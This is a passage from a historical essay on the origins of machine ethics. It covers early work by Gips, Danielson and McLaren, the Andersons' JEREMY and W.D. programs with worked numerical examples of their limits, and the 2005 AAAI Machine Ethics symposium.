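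The law had several advantages that ethics lacked. One was that much of it already existed as written rules. In 1986 Marek Sergot and his colleagues published a logic program based on the British Nationality Act 1981. Under the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after it came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the mother or father is a citizen or has settled there. A programmer can translate this almost phrase by phrase:

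1. Was the person born in the United Kingdom?
2. Was the birth after the Act came into force?
3. Was either parent, at that time, a citizen or settled there?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the person is a citizen. The word "settled" needs its own definition, which the Act provides. Gert's second rule, "Don't cause pain", is shorter and looks simpler, but no statute specifies whether it applies to the pain a dentist causes during treatment.

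Courts also publish their decisions. If two researchers write programs that predict who will win trade secret disputes, they can test both on the same fifty cases and compare the programs' answers with the judges'. Even a mistaken decision gives both researchers something to measure against. Ethics has very few institutions that publish decisions in this way. One is the engineers' board whose opinions McLaren used for SIROCCO, which probably helps explain why SIROCCO was among the few early ethical programs to be properly tested.

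A third advantage is that lawyers, law firms and government offices might pay for a program that finds the right precedent. It is harder to say who would have paid for Truth-Teller.

The 1987 Boston conference may have been more a result of the field of AI and law than its cause. Bruce Buchanan and Thomas Headrick had published an article on AI and legal reasoning in 1970, Thorne McCarty had described a program for reasoning about corporate tax law in 1977, and by 1987 there were already enough researchers to fill a conference. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a conference that year would have created machine ethics. A single comparison also cannot separate the effects of written rules, published answers and paying customers, since the law had all three.

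### Did the authors want different things?

Several researchers before 2005 asked different questions, which each could answer without reading the others' work. If a household robot spilled hot soup on a child, for example, Weld and Etzioni would ask which condition the planner should have protected. Friedman and Kahn would ask which person was to blame. Adams-Webber and Ford might have asked whether a program judges the accident as people do, and Danielson might have asked whether households with careful robots do better than households with careless ones.

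The difference in aims is well documented because most of the writers stated theirs. The claim that this difference kept a field from forming is an inference, and not an entirely convincing one. People with different aims can share a field if they work on the same problem, as psychologists and engineers both worked on chess. AI itself included people who wanted to understand the mind and people who wanted to sell useful programs, and Danielson's subject was similarly divided between moral science and moral engineering.

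Danielson's article also points to a rival field that may have mattered more: research on multiagent systems, in which several programs have to coordinate and cooperate without a common controller. This field was already well developed, with its own conferences and jobs. Danielson thought its aims fell just short of his own, since none of its programs understood harm to people. A computer scientist interested in cooperation between programs could join it without ever describing the work in terms of morality.

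### Did computer ethics take the available place?

Computer ethics, which Gips called the more "traditional" topic, was the obvious field for the subject, but it studied the conduct of people. A philosopher who wanted to write about ethics and computers in 1990 could find textbooks, courses and colleagues, but these focused on privacy and the ownership of software.

This probably drew people away in the 1980s and 1990s, though it is hard to find anyone who says so. By the early 2000s it was no longer much of an obstacle. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published Kari Coleman's article on a virtue ethic for computational agents in 2001 and Matthias's article on the responsibility gap in 2004. Arnellos and his co-authors presented their paper in 2004 at the seventh ETHICOMP, a conference on the social and ethical effects of information technology.

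Arnellos and colleagues also criticised earlier attempts to build moral agents for adding an existing moral theory to an agent ad hoc. They thought it more natural for morals to develop as part of the agent's own cognition. They criticised these attempts as a group, so some people outside the Andersons' circle had already begun to see them as a single body of work.

### Meetings that did not recur

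Gips's 1991 workshop in Florida came closer than any earlier meeting to starting a field. It included three papers on ethics in machines, but it belonged to a series that changed its theme each time. The first meeting had been about the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action leaves unchanged, and the third was about human expertise. Anyone who wrote a program for ethical reasoning after the Florida workshop therefore had no next meeting at which to present it.

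In the early 2000s Wallach, later Allen's co-author, helped to run workshops in Baden, Germany, for three summers. Ethical decisions by machines were on the programme, but as a fairly minor subject, so a regular meeting is not enough to create a field either. The lack of a regular meeting is well documented up to about 2000, but how much difference one would have made can only be inferred.

Several of the early authors also moved on to other work. Waldrop, a journalist, went on to write a book about the science of complexity. Gips became known for EagleEyes, a system that lets people with severe disabilities control a computer by moving their eyes. McCulloch died in 1969. But Danielson continued to publish on artificial morality, and McLaren, Ashley's former doctoral student, went from Truth-Teller to SIROCCO, one of the few cases in this history of a student continuing a teacher's project.

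Each time the subject died out, its authors may have left because no field existed, rather than the other way around. People tend to leave a subject that has no conferences, journals or grants. If several people had responded within a year or two to Gips's call to build ethical robots, he might have had a reason to continue.

### "Towards Machine Ethics"

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004 with Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen, another computer scientist. They presented it at the AAAI conference in San Jose, in a workshop on agent organisations run by Dignum, Corkill and colleagues (2004). AAAI lists ten papers in the workshop's proceedings, with theirs in a session on adaptation alongside a paper on how an agent can monitor itself and another on designing adaptive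 systems of agents. Machine ethics was thus first presented under that name to researchers in multiagent systems, a field Danielson had called a near neighbour.

The Andersons wanted to overcome the suspicion of science fiction, so they restricted themselves to immediate, practical concerns. According to Michael Anderson, the project had to show that a machine's behaviour can raise ethical concerns even if the machine is not fully autonomous, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does.

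Their first program, JEREMY, took its name from Jeremy Bentham and followed his theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it works. The user names each possible action and each person it would affect, then chooses from a short list how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. The program turns these choices into numbers:

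- **Pleasure:** very pleasurable 2, somewhat pleasurable 1, neither 0, somewhat displeasurable −1, very displeasurable −2.
- **Likelihood:** very likely 0.8, somewhat likely 0.5, not very likely 0.2.

It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. If two tie for the highest total, it presents both as equally correct.

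Suppose a family is deciding whether to drive to the coast. Ann would very likely enjoy the trip a great deal, Ben might enjoy it somewhat, and Cleo would very likely feel slightly carsick. If they stayed home, Ann might be a little disappointed, Ben wouldn't mind, and Cleo would very likely be pleased.

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drive to the coast** | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | **1.3** |
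| **Stay at home** | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | **0.3** |

JEREMY recommends the trip, which seems sensible. But its scale stops at −2, so it cannot distinguish a miserable afternoon from a disaster. Suppose Cleo has a heart condition and the journey would very likely kill her. The worst the user can enter for her is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The trip then scores 0.5, still more than 0.3, so JEREMY recommends it unless the user also enters the grief of the other two.

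Anderson, Anderson and Armen thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, because it could do the arithmetic strictly, remain impartial and consider every possible action. JEREMY considers only the actions its user enters. It supplies only the last of the four components Gips had listed for a consequentialist robot, and the user does the rest by describing the situation, thinking of the actions and predicting their results.

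JEREMY was meant to show that a machine could apply an ethical theory at all. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) called Bentham's theory ideally suited to this, but they did not think it was the right theory. By their standards, a good theory of action has to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be possible to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought Bentham's theory met all of these requirements except the last, since it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

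The second program, W.D., was named after W. D. Ross and used his duties. A user rated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program combined the ratings using a weight for each duty. Training could change the weights when the program's answer conflicted with a person's intuition. Ross had not given a way of deciding which duty prevails, and W.D. was an attempt to supply one.

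The team later concluded that simple weights cannot express how duties are related. A small example shows why. Suppose that the ratings run from 1 for a minor matter to 2 for a serious one, and that keeping a promise has weight p and preventing harm has weight h. Many people think we should keep a minor promise even if breaking it would spare somebody a minor inconvenience. They also think we should break a solemn promise to save a life. The program would then need:

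1 × p > 1 × h, and 2 × h > 2 × p

The first judgment requires p to be greater than h, and the second requires h to be greater than p. Neither judgment is odd, but no weights satisfy both, so more training would not help. Gips's weighted sum has a similar limitation. The Andersons discovered this limitation in duties because they had a program to train, which is some evidence for Gips's hope that programming a theory exposes its gaps.

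Every idea these programs required was available in 1991. The Andersons added persistence, and they wanted both to prevent machines from doing harm and to make ethical theory more precise, aims that earlier authors had usually kept apart. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* expresses the hope that the work might even lead to new ethical theories. A computer scientist and a philosopher could therefore both regard the project as research in their own subject. The Andersons were also married, so they did not need a conference to meet a collaborator from the other subject.

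### The symposium of 2005

A year after the workshop, the Andersons and Armen chaired a symposium called Machine Ethics in AAAI's autumn series, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005. AAAI (2005) published a report containing nineteen papers and a preface. For the first time, a group of researchers had answered a call for papers on the subject under that name, and a volume about it was available to read.

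Some of the contributors had been working on the subject for years. McLaren described the lessons from his two computational models, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Moor discussed the nature and importance of machine ethics, and Wallach, Allen and Smit compared top-down and bottom-up approaches. Susan Leigh Anderson criticised Asimov's laws. Other papers covered a utilitarian household robot, a logic for proving that a robot does only what is permitted, a statistical method for finding out what people commonly consider acceptable, and the legal status of machines.

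This variety meant the participants did not share a task. Researchers can test two chess programs against each other, but they cannot test a proof about permitted actions against a theory of a machine's legal status. Few of the papers reported working systems. Wallach counted only three presentations that had anything to do with implementation, and thought those were fairly primitive.

The boundaries of the subject were also still uncertain. Bickmore (2005) wrote about the ethics of using relational agents with older adults. These agents are programs designed to build a lasting relationship with their users. The paper would have suited the symposium on machine ethics, but it appeared in the report of another symposium in the same series, on AI in eldercare.

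The organisers rejected one author's paper but invited him to show a poster, and he complained that the report left out important work. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* objects that every paper on implementation relied on logic except one about neural networks, and that nobody considered reinforcement learning. The first objection is exaggerated, since the report includes the statistical method and JEREMY used arithmetic. The second is fairer. In 1952 McCulloch had described machines that learn good conduct from the results of their behaviour, and the nineteen titles do not suggest that anyone in Arlington took up his proposal.

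The symposium's organisers had a low opinion of earlier work, or perhaps did not know much of it. In their view, most earlier research had concerned how people use technology, a few writers had asked how people ought to treat machines, and only humans had done the ethical reasoning. That describes computer ethics and much of LaChat's article, but it leaves out Gips, Danielson, and Weld and Etzioni. It is also hard to reconcile with McLaren's programs, which reasoned about ethical cases in a limited way. When the Andersons later summarised the symposium, they cited only two works from before 2004, Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser.

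The Andersons gave more credit to earlier work as they found more of it. Their 2011 collection reprints Gips, Clarke and Hall, and includes a chapter by Danielson. McCulloch was still associated with a different tradition. The interviewers in *Towards Moral Machines* asked the Andersons whether they belonged to the line of thinkers who regard thought as calculation. The interviewers mentioned McCulloch and Pitts, but cited the 1943 paper on nerve cells and not McCulloch's talk on ethical robots. Michael Anderson replied that it was a bit of a stretch to go from wanting machines to treat people ethically to claiming that all thought is calculation.

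In the introduction to the collection, Anderson and Anderson describe its essays as "the first steps" in a new field. In one of those essays, from 1991, Gips had used almost the same words about two other papers.
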